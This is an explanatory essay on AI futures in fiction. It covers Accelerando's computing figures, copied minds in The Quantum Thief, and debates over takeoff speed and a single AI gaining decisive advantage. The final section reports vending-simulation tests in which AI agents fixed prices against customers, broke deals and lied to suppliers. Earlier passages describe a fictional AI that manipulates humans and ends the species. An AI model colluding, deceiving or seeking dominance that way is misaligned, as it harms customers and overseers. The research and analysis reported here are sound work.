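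In the late 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose name Manfred gives to the method used on the lobsters, estimated the human brain's capacity at about 10^8 MIPS. He started from an estimate that a computer of about 1,000 MIPS could match the image processing in a human retina, and scaled this up by the size of the brain. Stross's figure for a brain is ten billion times as high as Moravec's. It is also far higher than the figure implied in his first chapter, where a ten-petaflop processor has about a tenth of the lowest plausible capacity of a brain.

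| Source of the figure | Implied power of one brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate | 10^8 MIPS |
| First chapter: ten petaflops is a tenth of the lower bound | 10^11 MIPS |
| Second chapter: 45,000 babies a day add 10^23 MIPS | 2 × 10^18 MIPS |
| Fourth chapter: nine billion people have 10^28 MIPS | 10^18 MIPS |

The first-chapter figure is based on counting one floating-point operation as one instruction, which is rough but can't explain a ten-million-fold gap. More likely, Stross calculated the later figures in instructions per second and mislabeled them "MIPS". Dividing them by a million gives about 10^12 MIPS per brain, ten or twenty times his original lower bound. That is still ten thousand times Moravec's estimate, but in 1998 nobody knew the right value to within a factor of ten thousand.

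Stross's figure of 45,000 births a day is a stranger mistake. When the novel came out, there were roughly 360,000 births a day worldwide, eight times as many. At Stross's rate, the population would have shrunk quickly and could never have reached nine billion.

Next comes the threshold of one MIPS per gram. Stross gives the planets a combined mass of 2 × 10^27 kilograms, a little low but close enough, which is 2 × 10^30 grams. The threshold is therefore 2 × 10^30 MIPS. In the fourth chapter the machines have reached 10^33 MIPS, so the solar system is at

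10^33 ÷ (2 × 10^30) = 500 MIPS per gram.

The narrator says only that it "exceeds one". The same passage also contains a smaller error in the total for a thousand trillion processors, each a tenth as powerful as a brain. They come to about 10^32 MIPS, which fits the narrator's claim that they outdo humanity ten thousand times over, but the narrator gives the total as 10^33.

Stross has the number of processors double every twenty million seconds, or about seven and a half months. At that pace, going from one MIPS per gram to 500 takes nine doublings, or a little under six years. The threshold of one MIPS per gram was therefore passed some years before the fourth chapter opens, and none of the characters mentions it. They had no reason to, because the measure averages computing power over the mass of the planets, most of which is Jupiter, and Jupiter's mass has no effect on what a computer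 on Earth can do. If Jupiter had half its mass, the same machines would have reached the Singularity earlier by this measure.

The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more to the story. At the threshold, the machines have about two hundred times humanity's brainpower by Stross's figures, but would have two trillion times by Moravec's. That difference, a factor of ten billion, is about 33 doublings, so with Moravec's estimate and the novel's pace of growth, machines would have overtaken people about twenty-one years sooner. Stross's higher estimate gives the Macx family an extra generation in which they still matter.

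Stross meant a doubling time of twenty million seconds, or about seven and a half months, as a sign of runaway change in the 2030s, but the computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown at a similar rate. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated, from data through mid-2026, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. The two figures measure different things, since Stross counts every processor in existence and Epoch counts only the AI chips sold in a single quarter. The difference between the rates also compounds. Over a decade, doubling every nine months multiplies a quantity by about 10,000, while doubling every twenty million seconds multiplies it by more than 50,000.

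Computing power in Accelerando doesn't keep growing at its early pace for long. In the fifth decade the solar system is at about 1,000 MIPS per gram, only one doubling above the fourth-chapter figure, whereas a full decade at the earlier pace would have brought sixteen doublings. Stross has a good explanation for the slowdown. Nearly all the matter in the solar system lies deep inside planets, where nobody can reach it, so growth stalls until someone takes the planets apart, and then it jumps. Late in the fifth chapter, shells of computers holding barely a thousandth of the planets' mass reach 10^42 MIPS. The narrator says this would support a billion civilisations like the one before the planets were dismantled, which is correct, since that civilisation had 10^33 MIPS.

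The Sun doesn't give out enough energy to run this many instructions on ordinary computers at room temperature. Its output is about 4 × 10^26 watts, and 10^42 MIPS is 10^48 instructions a second, which leaves 4 × 10^-22 joules for each instruction even if the shells catch all the light. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, about seven times as much. The machines would have to run extremely cold or use *reversible* computing, which avoids erasing anything. But if Stross did mix up MIPS with instructions per second, each instruction gets a million times more energy, which would be enough.

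### A nice takeoff or an extinction

The 2025 LessWrong post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* recommends the novel to people who expect a slow takeoff. It criticises them for usually picturing only the first few years, when life is still recognisable, and never explaining what the world looks like once superintelligence is everywhere. Many of them hope that defensive technology will maintain a balance of power in which something like an ordinary economy carries on. The author considers this unlikely but wanted to see it worked out in full, and thought Stross had already done so. The world in the novel seemed to the author about as optimistic as such a scenario could plausibly be, unless someone built a powerful friendly AI to impose permanent safeguards.

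Stross said in the comments that the book was older than the post suggested, and much darker. The post had dated the writing to between 2001 and 2005, which is roughly when the stories and then the novel appeared in print. Stross told Boing Boing (2003) that he wrote "Lobsters", the first story, in 1998 or early 1999, and he has said 1998 since. In May 2026, posting on Hacker News as cstross, he added that *Asimov's* magazine published it in 2002 and that it made the Hugo shortlist in 2003. Both dates are a year late. The novel's own publication history and the trade magazine *Locus* both give June 2001 for the story's publication, and the programmer Hal Finney was already passing on news of the Hugo nomination in May 2002, in a message to a mailing list that Stross belonged to (Finney (2002), *Lobsters by Charles Stross*).

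*Asimov's* published the stories from June 2001 to December 2004, and the novel came out on 5 July 2005. Locus' *Charles Stross* (2008) wrongly says that the series finished with "Elector" in 2004. The novel's publication history puts "Elector" in the October/November issue and a ninth story, "Survivor", in December. Stross had begun writing the stories during the dot-com boom, when, he says, it was already obvious where things were going.

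Stross's main objection was that the post had missed that Aineko is the narrator. Aineko appears in the first chapter as a Sony robot cat that Manfred improves in his spare time. According to Stross, it is a superhuman AI that isn't benevolent and has worked out that people are easier to manipulate if it looks like a pet. He said that most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and that the "survivors" in the last chapter are simulations Aineko runs for its own reasons. In 2026 he went further and said that the entire species is extinct by the end. The post's author admitted to having missed or forgotten the part about Aineko.

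This is easy to miss. Even Canavan, a professional critic, describes the narrator only as omniscient and sarcastic. The post was also bound to be more cheerful than the novel, because it collected the bulletins and cut as much of the family's story as it could to avoid spoiling the plot. The bulletins announce that death is abolished and life is triumphant, which is closer to advertising than to news if Aineko wrote them.

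Even a reader who trusts the narrator has reasons to doubt that the takeoff is nice. After the moment of maximum change, about two billion mostly unmodified people are left scrambling in the ruins, with no idea what has happened to everyone else. The other eight in ten people have joined the new civilisation. On the post's reading, they can be counted as alive, richer and cleverer than before, but Stross counts them as gone because, as Sirhan says, anyone who goes all the way into Economics 2.0 comes out as a list of transactions.

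## Copied minds and their owners in The Quantum Thief

The copied people in Hannu Rajaniemi's trilogy keep their grudges and their feelings for lost loves, whereas Stross's characters lose their identities when they join the machine economy. Copies do most of the work in Rajaniemi's solar system, and its societies disagree mainly about who owns them.

The hero, Jean le Flambeur, is a thief who has lost most of his memory. In the 2014 Locus interview *Hannu Rajaniemi Posthuman Utopias*, Rajaniemi said he had wondered what a gentleman thief would steal in a society without scarcity. He found an answer in the *no-cloning theorem* of quantum mechanics, which rules out making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The state can be moved, but moving it destroys the original.

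Because an unknown quantum state can't be copied, a thief has to take it from its owner, whereas a digital file can be stolen by copying it. The no-cloning theorem therefore gives the holder part of a property right, protection from piracy, without courts or police. It doesn't prevent theft or settle who should own the state. The maker can also prepare another, because they know how the first was made. The physicist Stephen Wiesner relied on the maker's knowledge around 1970 when he designed unforgeable quantum banknotes, for which the bank keeps a secret record of each note's state.

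### The Founders and their gogols

Minds made of ordinary data have no such protection. The Sobornost, which rules the inner solar system, consists of uploaded minds called *gogols* that their owners can copy, edit and put to work. As Gill suggests in the fan guide *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince*, the name probably comes from Nikolai Gogol's *Dead Souls*, in which a swindler buys dead serfs who are still on the tax rolls.

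A few Founders, including Matjek Chen and Joséphine Pellegrini, have copied themselves in enormous numbers. The members of each *copy clan* are called by their Founder's surname in lowercase, as in chens and pellegrinis. Most other uploaded people are slaves, and nearly all Sobornost technology runs on large numbers of them, according to the blog SelfAwarePatterns. The Founders live forever, but ordinary minds don't get the same immortality, according to *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

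The Sobornost justifies all this with the Great Common Task, an idea it takes from the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, who wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. The Sobornost regards quantum mechanics as filth and refuses to use quantum technology, because quantum states can't be copied and so can be lost for good. Its servants, the gogol pirates, steal the minds of living people and upload them, which they can presumably justify as saving lives.

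"Lena" (2021), a short story by the British writer Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm, also depicts mass slavery, but without an empire. It imitates an encyclopedia article about the first usable scan of a human brain, taken from a researcher named Miguel Acevedo. Other people share the scan without his permission, and American courts decide that he has no right to control it. It becomes the most copied brain in the world, partly because each copy wakes up cheerful and eager to help. Acevedo gains no power from his copies because they own nothing and other people decide when to run them, whereas the Founders own both the copies and the computers.

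### The zoku and their jewels

The zoku, the Sobornost's main rivals, descend from clubs of online gamers. They keep their minds in jewels as quantum information. Hockings explains in *Review of The Quantum Thief* that nobody can copy such a mind, so it can die, which horrifies the Sobornost. This protects zoku citizens from being copied into armies of slaves, but it also means they can't keep backups.

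The zoku's scarce resource is *entanglement*, a link between quantum objects that makes measurements on them agree more closely than any prearranged plan could. Some readers complain that Rajaniemi uses it to send messages faster than light. Gwern, in *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, replies that the zoku use it only to coordinate. Entanglement can improve coordination without carrying a message. In one standard test, two players who can't communicate win at most 75 per cent of the time without entanglement and about 85 per cent with it, yet neither learns anything about what the other was asked.

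Members earn entanglement by doing what their zoku wants, which gives their own requests more weight. Mundy Reimer, in a 2020 review of *The Causal Angel*, notes that this favours conformists, since people gain freedom by wanting what the majority already wants. Although the theorem protects zoku minds from being copied, the jewels still change their owners. Gwern describes them as slowly brainwashing a member into an appendage of the group, and one zoku elder in the story is looking for a way to want something else.

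Near the start of the third book, which Rajaniemi published in part as *The Causal Angel (Excerpt)* (2014), the thief robs such a society. The Highway-zoku manages space traffic and pays entanglement, a currency that can't be forged, to anyone who solves a traffic problem. The thief uses a swarm of programs to secretly create a problem, then solves it and collects the reward. Next he sells other ships a contract too complicated for anyone to check, and skims off some of their earnings. He also bids up certain routes until the zoku moves the ship he is chasing to a slower one. The zoku's members can't object, because their jewels force them to follow the group's will. A ship that has lost an auction refuses to accept the result, and a battle breaks out.

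### Time and privacy on Mars

The Oubliette is a city that walks across Mars on mechanical legs. According to its own history, its founders were rebel slaves whose minds had run the machines that made the planet habitable. Its citizens hate gogols and live in human bodies. They pay for things with Time, which they keep in a Watch. According to Gill, the money seems to be quantum as well, which would make it hard to counterfeit. A citizen whose Time runs out enters the Quiet. The city stores the body and puts the mind to work in one of its machines until it is the citizen's turn to live again.

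Everyone therefore owns themselves part of the time, and the city owns their labour for the rest. This is fairer than the Sobornost's system because even the rich eventually serve, but courts can send people into the Quiet early as punishment.

A system called *gevulot* also protects privacy by letting two people agree on what each may see and remember of the other, down to a face or a conversation. The city keeps the memories in a shared store and encrypts them according to those agreements. People can't make such agreements in the public squares, where everyone is visible.

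The system has a master key, which secret rulers called cryptarchs have used to falsify citizens' memories, including what they remember of their history, so the story of the slave revolt is unreliable. By the third book, a young detective named Isidore has the key. He means well, but he uses it to help the thief search the whole city's records without the consent of the people whose memories he opens.

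### The Dilemma Prison

The trilogy opens in a Sobornost prison that is supposed to teach criminals to cooperate. Rajaniemi told Locus that he got the idea from *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's book on the prisoner's dilemma. In Reactor's *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (2011), which reprints the first chapter, le Flambeur and a many-eyed military mind face each other with guns. Both do well if both hold fire, and it hurts a little if both shoot. A prisoner who holds fire while the other shoots does worst, and each always has an incentive to shoot.

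The novel gives no scores, but Axelrod's usual ones fit. The first number in each box is yours.

| | The other holds fire | The other shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold fire** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You shoot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single game, shooting earns more whatever the other player does. Repetition can change that. The military mind plays *tit-for-tat*, which means it holds fire at first and then does whatever its opponent did last time. Suppose that after each game there is a probability w of another. Holding fire every time against tit-for-tat earns

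3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

Shooting every time earns 5 once and then 1 in every later game, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w), which is no better than holding fire if w is at least 1/2. Shooting every second game earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − w²), which is no better if w is at least 2/3. Cooperation can therefore last if a series averages at least three games. Le Flambeur knows that he has exactly two games left in the round, which is the worst condition for cooperation because neither player has any reason to hold fire in the last game.

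The prison also selects for winning rather than cooperation. A prisoner who outscores his neighbours at the end of a round gets copies of himself in their cells, and the prison erases the losers. Tit-for-tat can at best draw with the opponent it is playing, so it has to make up the points elsewhere. After some fourteen thousand bullets, le Flambeur has worked on his acting so that he can look peaceful while he prepares to shoot. The jailers, called Archons, say that selection will produce cooperators, but it produces winners, some of whom are better liars.

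A prisoner who always shoots needs a constant supply of neighbours who never shoot. Each cell has four neighbours, so one shooter among four peaceful prisoners earns 20 points a game, while each of them earns only 9 if its other neighbours are peaceful. The shooter wins, and its copies move into the neighbouring cells. But a shooter surrounded by its own copies earns just 4 points, against 12 for a peaceful prisoner among peaceful ones.

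#### Meeting yourself

The All-Defector, the prison's legendary monster, gets that trust by appearing to each prisoner as the prisoner's own copy. Le Flambeur meets what looks like another le Flambeur relaxing by a swimming pool. He makes a joke and points a finger instead of a gun, and the All-Defector shoots him.

His mistake was natural. If two perfect copies are in identical cells with no randomness, they will make the same choice. The only possible results are then 3 each or 1 each, so holding fire looks plainly better. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrational* in 1983. Many decision theorists reject it because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and each would gain by shooting if the other's choice were fixed.

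Even someone who accepts the reasoning has to be careful with a copy that somebody has edited. Let p be the probability that the copy will do the same as you, whichever you choose. Holding fire then has an expected score of 3p. Shooting has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p.

Holding fire is better only if p is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The Archons alter every prisoner's brain slightly after each death, so p for two copies may start close to 100 per cent and fall below the threshold without either noticing. The All-Defector looks like a perfect match, but p is zero for anyone who holds fire against it. Le Flambeur gets a warning when the other man knows something about military minds that he doesn't, but he accepts the explanation that this copy has been around longer.

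Hockings finds it ironic that people who hate quantum mechanics built this place, because in a quantum version of the game, players who share entanglement can reach an equilibrium in which both do well. But Simon Benjamin and Patrick Hayden showed in 2001 that this equilibrium disappears if the players may make any quantum move, rather than only the limited set in the original proposal.

Having several million copies also weakens le Flambeur's position after his rescue, because he can be replaced. He tells Mieli, the warrior who gets him out, that prison has reformed him and he can no longer steal. When she asks her ship to throw him out so that she can fetch another copy, he quickly admits that he still has some selfish impulses.

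### Why copies stop obeying

Copies begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences, and Matjek Chen is an extreme case. An insurance company copied his mind when he was four, and this copy has spent centuries on a simulated beach, waiting for his parents. The adult Chen became a Founder and created the machines that destroyed Earth. When the boy asks awkward questions, the thief considers resetting his mind to a few days earlier so that he forgets them. The thief decides not to, but the boy could not have stopped him.

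The Founders use such powers routinely. Pellegrini touches Mieli's face and removes her confusion about which Mieli went to prison, then tells her not to worry about who is who, since "they are all you". The thief leaves prison with locks on his thoughts and copy protection on his mind. Within the clans, older copies also command *xiao* (Chinese for filial piety) from younger ones.

An editor needs to know that the copy giving the orders is genuine. Anyone who copies a mind can copy a password stored in it, so a Founder's code is a memory at the core of that Founder's character. Chen's is the memory of watching his father's murder on a live video feed. Pellegrini's is of wishing, as she died, that le Flambeur would come back to her. On Gwern's reading, the Founders treat anyone who wants the same thing as the same person, and so trust them. The drawback is that the Founders can never get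 over these experiences. A very good mimic also threatens this system, and according to Reimer, the All-Defector wins by simulating its opponents' minds.

Copies that want the same thing can still be rivals. Kant quotes a remark attributed to Francis I of France about his rival, the emperor Charles V, that he wanted what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan. If every pellegrini wants le Flambeur to return *to her*, the copies are in the same position. They can avoid this rivalry only if each wants him to return to a pellegrini and doesn't mind which one.

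Different clans agree even less. Sumanguru, another Founder, wants enemies to destroy, which makes lasting peace with him difficult. The Founders have a reason to keep their quarrels quiet as long as they need each other for the Great Common Task, but no court has authority over them. By the third book the Sobornost is in civil war, and several clans are separately hunting Mieli for what she carries in her head.

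### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which came out the same year as *The Quantum Thief*, addresses a version of the same problem. It defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Shulman expects competition to favour such groups. An employer could save a worker's mind at its most alert, run a copy for an hour, then delete it and start a fresh one, which might raise output several times over. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted, whereas a selfish copy would try to escape.

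Deletion also solves the problem of drift. The group tests one saved mind thoroughly for loyalty, copies it as often as necessary, and replaces every copy before it has time to change. The Founders could do this, but they want long-lived copies with ranks and histories, and their religion is about never losing anyone. They delete prisoners readily, but deleting their own copies would be harder, so those copies drift.

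Shulman didn't think the willingness to be deleted was far-fetched. He cited a survey that asked philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a person's body and builds a duplicate. Slightly more thought the person would survive than thought the person would die. The teleporter case, as he said, involves only one successor, so the survey doesn't show how people would feel about dying while a sibling copy lives on.

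The difference becomes alarming in war. Suppose either of two powers can destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would regard those losses as a catastrophe. A superorganism could replace its dead by copying the survivors, so Shulman compares the loss to everyday deletion and replacement. But his example requires the first strike to destroy everybody. A clan with one hidden backup can return, as the Culture warship in *Excession* could after storing its mind with friends, so an attacker that can't destroy every backup has less reason to strike.

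The same techniques could make peace easier. Two clans that distrust each other could send joint teams of inspectors into both territories, allow the teams only short public messages, and regularly reset the inspectors' minds so that they carry no secrets home. Shulman thought that enough such agreements might together produce a singleton.

Robin Hanson was unconvinced, arguing in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups because parts that adapt to different jobs tend to develop different values. A clan that keeps resetting its members to one saved mind avoids this but loses what they learned, and the mind that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson expects property, contracts and trade to secure most of the same cooperation with fewer resources. An upload could even agree before its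 creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running.

Rajaniemi's war supports Hanson on one point, since the clans are huge and still can't hold the Sobornost together. But Hanson's contracts need someone to enforce them, and a gogol can complain only to its owner. Hanson himself says uploads would need enforced property rights to avoid being enslaved by copies of other people. In the Sobornost, the strongest copies have already enslaved others, and no one is left to enforce those rights against them.

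### Dragons

Rajaniemi also had to explain why the copied minds hadn't lost to more intelligent ones. The trilogy has AIs that aren't based on human minds, called *dragons*. Gill says the Sobornost created them to improve on the human mind, but they have no consciousness or sense of self, and their makers had to shut them away in simulated worlds. According to Gwern, they sacrifice every human value to growth and power, and every faction has agreed not to build anything that might become one. People use human-like minds or ordinary software instead.

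The ban is fragile, like most bans on a winning weapon, and Chen's dragons eat Earth. The dragons are reputed to be uncontrollable, but they evidently obeyed at least one order, since the thief hides in the simulated beach of Chen's childhood, the one place they are forbidden to touch.

SelfAwarePatterns reports that Rajaniemi, in an interview, described the dragons as a useful plot device that kept the story about human-like agents, and said he didn't necessarily expect the future to be like that. Without this device, the Sobornost economy makes little sense, because nobody would use an enslaved human mind, with its boredom and memories, to run a machine that a purpose-built AI could run more cheaply. The Founders' workforce would lose its value, and the Founders would probably lose their positions to whoever controlled the best dragons. Uploading also arrives before general AI in the trilogy,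 while the real order so far looks like the reverse.

Copying would still matter. Shulman's January 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the superorganism argument to intelligent software in general. Owners of such software would also have to worry about drift, theft and impostors. They couldn't use the Founders' method of telling friend from foe, because a dragon has no memories of a murdered father or lost lover.

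## Would many machine minds stay many?

Rajaniemi needed the ban on dragons to keep stronger minds from taking over. Banks and Stross also needed something to stop one mind or alliance from ending up in charge.

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. In 2005 he thought it "more likely true than not", and pointed to the growth of human societies from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. That trend is weaker than it looks, because empires also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. The better arguments for a singleton concern things that machine minds could do that states can't.

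### How one mind could pull ahead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a lead big enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. Whether any project gets one depends largely on how long takeoff lasts compared with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is three months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts ten years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. The leader also has to use its advantage. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but didn't use that lead to take over the world. Bostrom thought a machine might have fewer reasons to hold back, partly because it wouldn't have to persuade generals or voters.

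The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a short takeoff because an AI can work on its own design. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. While each neutron produced, on average, slightly less than one more neutron, the reaction died away. Once the average rose slightly above one, the reaction kept growing until someone pushed the control rods back in. A small gain in an AI's ability to improve itself might set off similar growth, and a project a few weeks ahead of its rivals would reach that point first. This assumes that the AI gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they get harder to find. Yudkowsky treated that as an open question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and it remains open.

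A lead can also come from size. In a human company, the work of coordination grows faster than the number of employees, which eventually limits how big the company can get. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, would largely escape this limit and could profitably take over much larger parts of the economy than any company owns now. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many: AI and increasing returns* adds that an owner with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model. If the better model gets 20 per cent more out of each chip, output rises to 2.4 times its earlier level. Epoch assumed stable prices, though, and a firm that doubles its output usually has to sell it for less. The copies would also have to stay loyal, and Hanson doubts they would in groups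 this large.

### Merging by agreement

Minds that are evenly matched might still become one voluntarily. In July 2008, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, pointed out that two companies that want to cooperate can do either. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have more trouble getting managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, since two AIs could build a third and hand over everything they owned. If one of them wants to maximise U₁ and the other U₂, the new AI could maximise

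wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that they settle by bargaining.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a complication that Dai had found by September. Two rational AIs may refuse to merge into any AI that is rational by the usual standards of decision theory, yet agree to merge into an irrational one. Suppose two AIs want the same star for incompatible purposes. A war would give each an even chance of winning but destroy a fifth of the star's value. If the whole star is worth 100 to each AI, war is worth 40 to each and tossing a coin for the star is worth 50, so both prefer the coin. But an AI that maximises the weighted sum never has a positive reason to toss it. Unless w is exactly one half, it gives the star to the favoured side. The two AIs could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary AI with the winner's goal, but by then the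 loser would want to back out.

The AIs also have to know each other's goals before they merge. Nobody can find a present-day AI model's goals written out inside it, and a rival has strong reason to lie about its own. Building the successor together helps, because both sides can watch the work, but only if they can tell from a design what goals the finished machine will have. A program that can copy itself anywhere may also be able to break a promise and hide more easily than a government can.

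Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would solve these problems among themselves and that people couldn't take part. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals and expected them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, which would leave people facing what looked to them like a single government. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes Hanson's advice to think about a future full of capable robots as one thinks about choosing a country to retire to, where honest courts matter more than whether the locals share your values. Hanson's robots respect property partly because they need the law to deal with each other, and Dai worried that robots that can merge would need it less.

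### Why a lead might not last

Hanson argued against Yudkowsky at length on Overcoming Bias in 2008. He expected progress in AI to come from many small improvements by many teams, which hire each other's staff, buy each other's tools and read each other's papers. A secretive project would give up most of this, so to pull ahead it would have to improve faster alone than all the other teams do while sharing. Hanson also looked at how farming and industry had each made economies grow far faster than before. The places that began early benefited greatly but did not gain permanent control. Britain industrialised first and acquired an enormous empire, but the United States and Germany had both overtaken its economy by the First World War.

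Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable, and investors will have put money into dozens of rivals. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. In a takeoff this gradual, the leader would face competitors who already had powerful AI.

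Trade may protect weaker minds too. A leading mind that does everything better than its rivals can still gain by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest from them. But if it can train specialist copies of itself, it needs rivals only for what it can't copy, such as a mine, a patent or someone's private records.

Rivals can also join forces, as most of Europe eventually did against Napoleon. It took them several attempts because each ally preferred to leave the fighting to the others. Rucker's small boppers lost at GAX's factory for the same reason.

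### What a small difference in speed does

Take two AI projects that start level. One doubles its capability every six months and the other every nine. After t years the faster one has doubled 2t times and the slower one 4t/3 times, so the gap between them is

2^(2t − 4t/3) = 2^(2t/3).

After three years the gap is fourfold. It takes about ten years to reach a hundredfold, and governments and competitors are unlikely to do nothing for that long. If ten projects as slow as the second one pooled all their resources, the leader would need five years to overtake them.

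If ideas leak, so that each slower project can always copy what the leader had a year ago, the gap can never exceed fourfold, because the leader doubles twice in a year. The gap reaches fourfold after three years and stays there, so the ten slower projects combined remain ahead of the leader permanently.

A feedback loop changes the result far more than a difference in speed does. Suppose that each project's doublings take 10 per cent less time than the one before, because better AI speeds up research. The leader's doublings then take 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on. The whole infinite series adds up to

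6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

No real project could double infinitely often in five years, so something would have to slow it down, perhaps a shortage of electricity or experiments that take a fixed time. Until then the gap grows very quickly, even though the slower project speeds up in the same way.

| Time since the start | Steady growth | Steady growth, one-year leak | Speeding up | Speeding up, one-year leak |
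|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times | 14 times | 14 times |
| 4 years | 6 times | 4 times | 260 times | 96 times |

Leaked ideas still help rivals when growth speeds up, but a year-old idea is much less useful if the leader has doubled six or seven times since having it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this point against the gradualists in a 2019 post, arguing that even a soft takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. Christiano may therefore be right that takeoff lasts years but wrong about who is left at the end.

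"Capability" also covers several different things. A country with a hundred nuclear missiles can deter one with thousands, so even a hundredfold lead in research might not let the leader give its rivals orders. But that lead might equally be more than enough if the research produces a way to disable the missiles.

### How the novels stop a winner

Banks relies on shared values. In Bostrom's account, a society can become a singleton without a ruler if all its members come to want basically the same things, and the Minds nearly do. Even the conspirators in *Excession* disagreed with the other Minds mainly about methods. The Culture is perhaps better described as a singleton with hostile neighbours, since it doesn't control the galaxy and powers like the Idirans can fight it. Banks also tacitly assumes that takeoff ended long ago. In *Excession*, warships from a war fought centuries earlier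 are still worth stealing. They wouldn't be if a rival doubled its capability every six months, or even every ten years.

In *Accelerando* everyone competes all the time, which would normally produce winners. At least early on, it doesn't, because nobody can keep anything to themselves. Manfred gives his inventions away, companies swap subsidiaries, and the alien virus improves Earth's companies in general rather than one owner's. This is an extreme version of the leaky case in the table. Stross gives no reason why economies of scale shouldn't take over once the machines control most of the matter in the inner solar system, and perhaps they do.

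Rajaniemi uses a war and a ban to keep many minds from becoming one. The ban on dragons removes the feedback loop of self-improvement, since human-like minds can be copied but apparently not improved without limit, and the war keeps the Founders from combining. Neither is reliable, because the ban is fragile and wars often end with a winner. The Founders also share a project that would end in a singleton, and their solar system stays multipolar mostly because they cannot agree on who should run the project.

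### AI agents run shops

Since 2025, researchers have let ordinary AI agents compete, though they can't test superhuman minds. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, built *Vending-Bench 2*, which has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models with $500 each run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another.

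They soon started fixing prices. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena. In June, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose price-fixing. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reported that in Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

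The cartels were not very stable. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew they were all AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. All three bought drinks at $1.50. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch). If customers simply choose the cheapest machine, the cut lowered Sol's profit per drink from 65 cents to 64 and tripled its sales. Opus 5 went on to break eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times credits Opus 5 with the highest balance, $11,182, but that was its average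 when it ran a machine alone.

These agents could make promises but couldn't prove they would keep them, so we can learn little from them about Dai's mergers, which depend on minds that can check each other's goals. They do show that agents will try to collude against customers without being told to.

None of the three newer models tested in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, though it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. If one developer's models can change this much in about two months, price-fixing probably depends more on training than on anything inherent in machine markets.

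Agents can also keep prices high without agreeing on anything. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez ran a repeated market with two sellers and compared three kinds of supervision: logging the prices, asking the agent to revise its price once, and vetoing the price. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's price down to the competitive level, while a request to revise brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's price below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its price too high under all three. A regulator in a mixed economy of AIs might therefore need a different method for each kind of mind.

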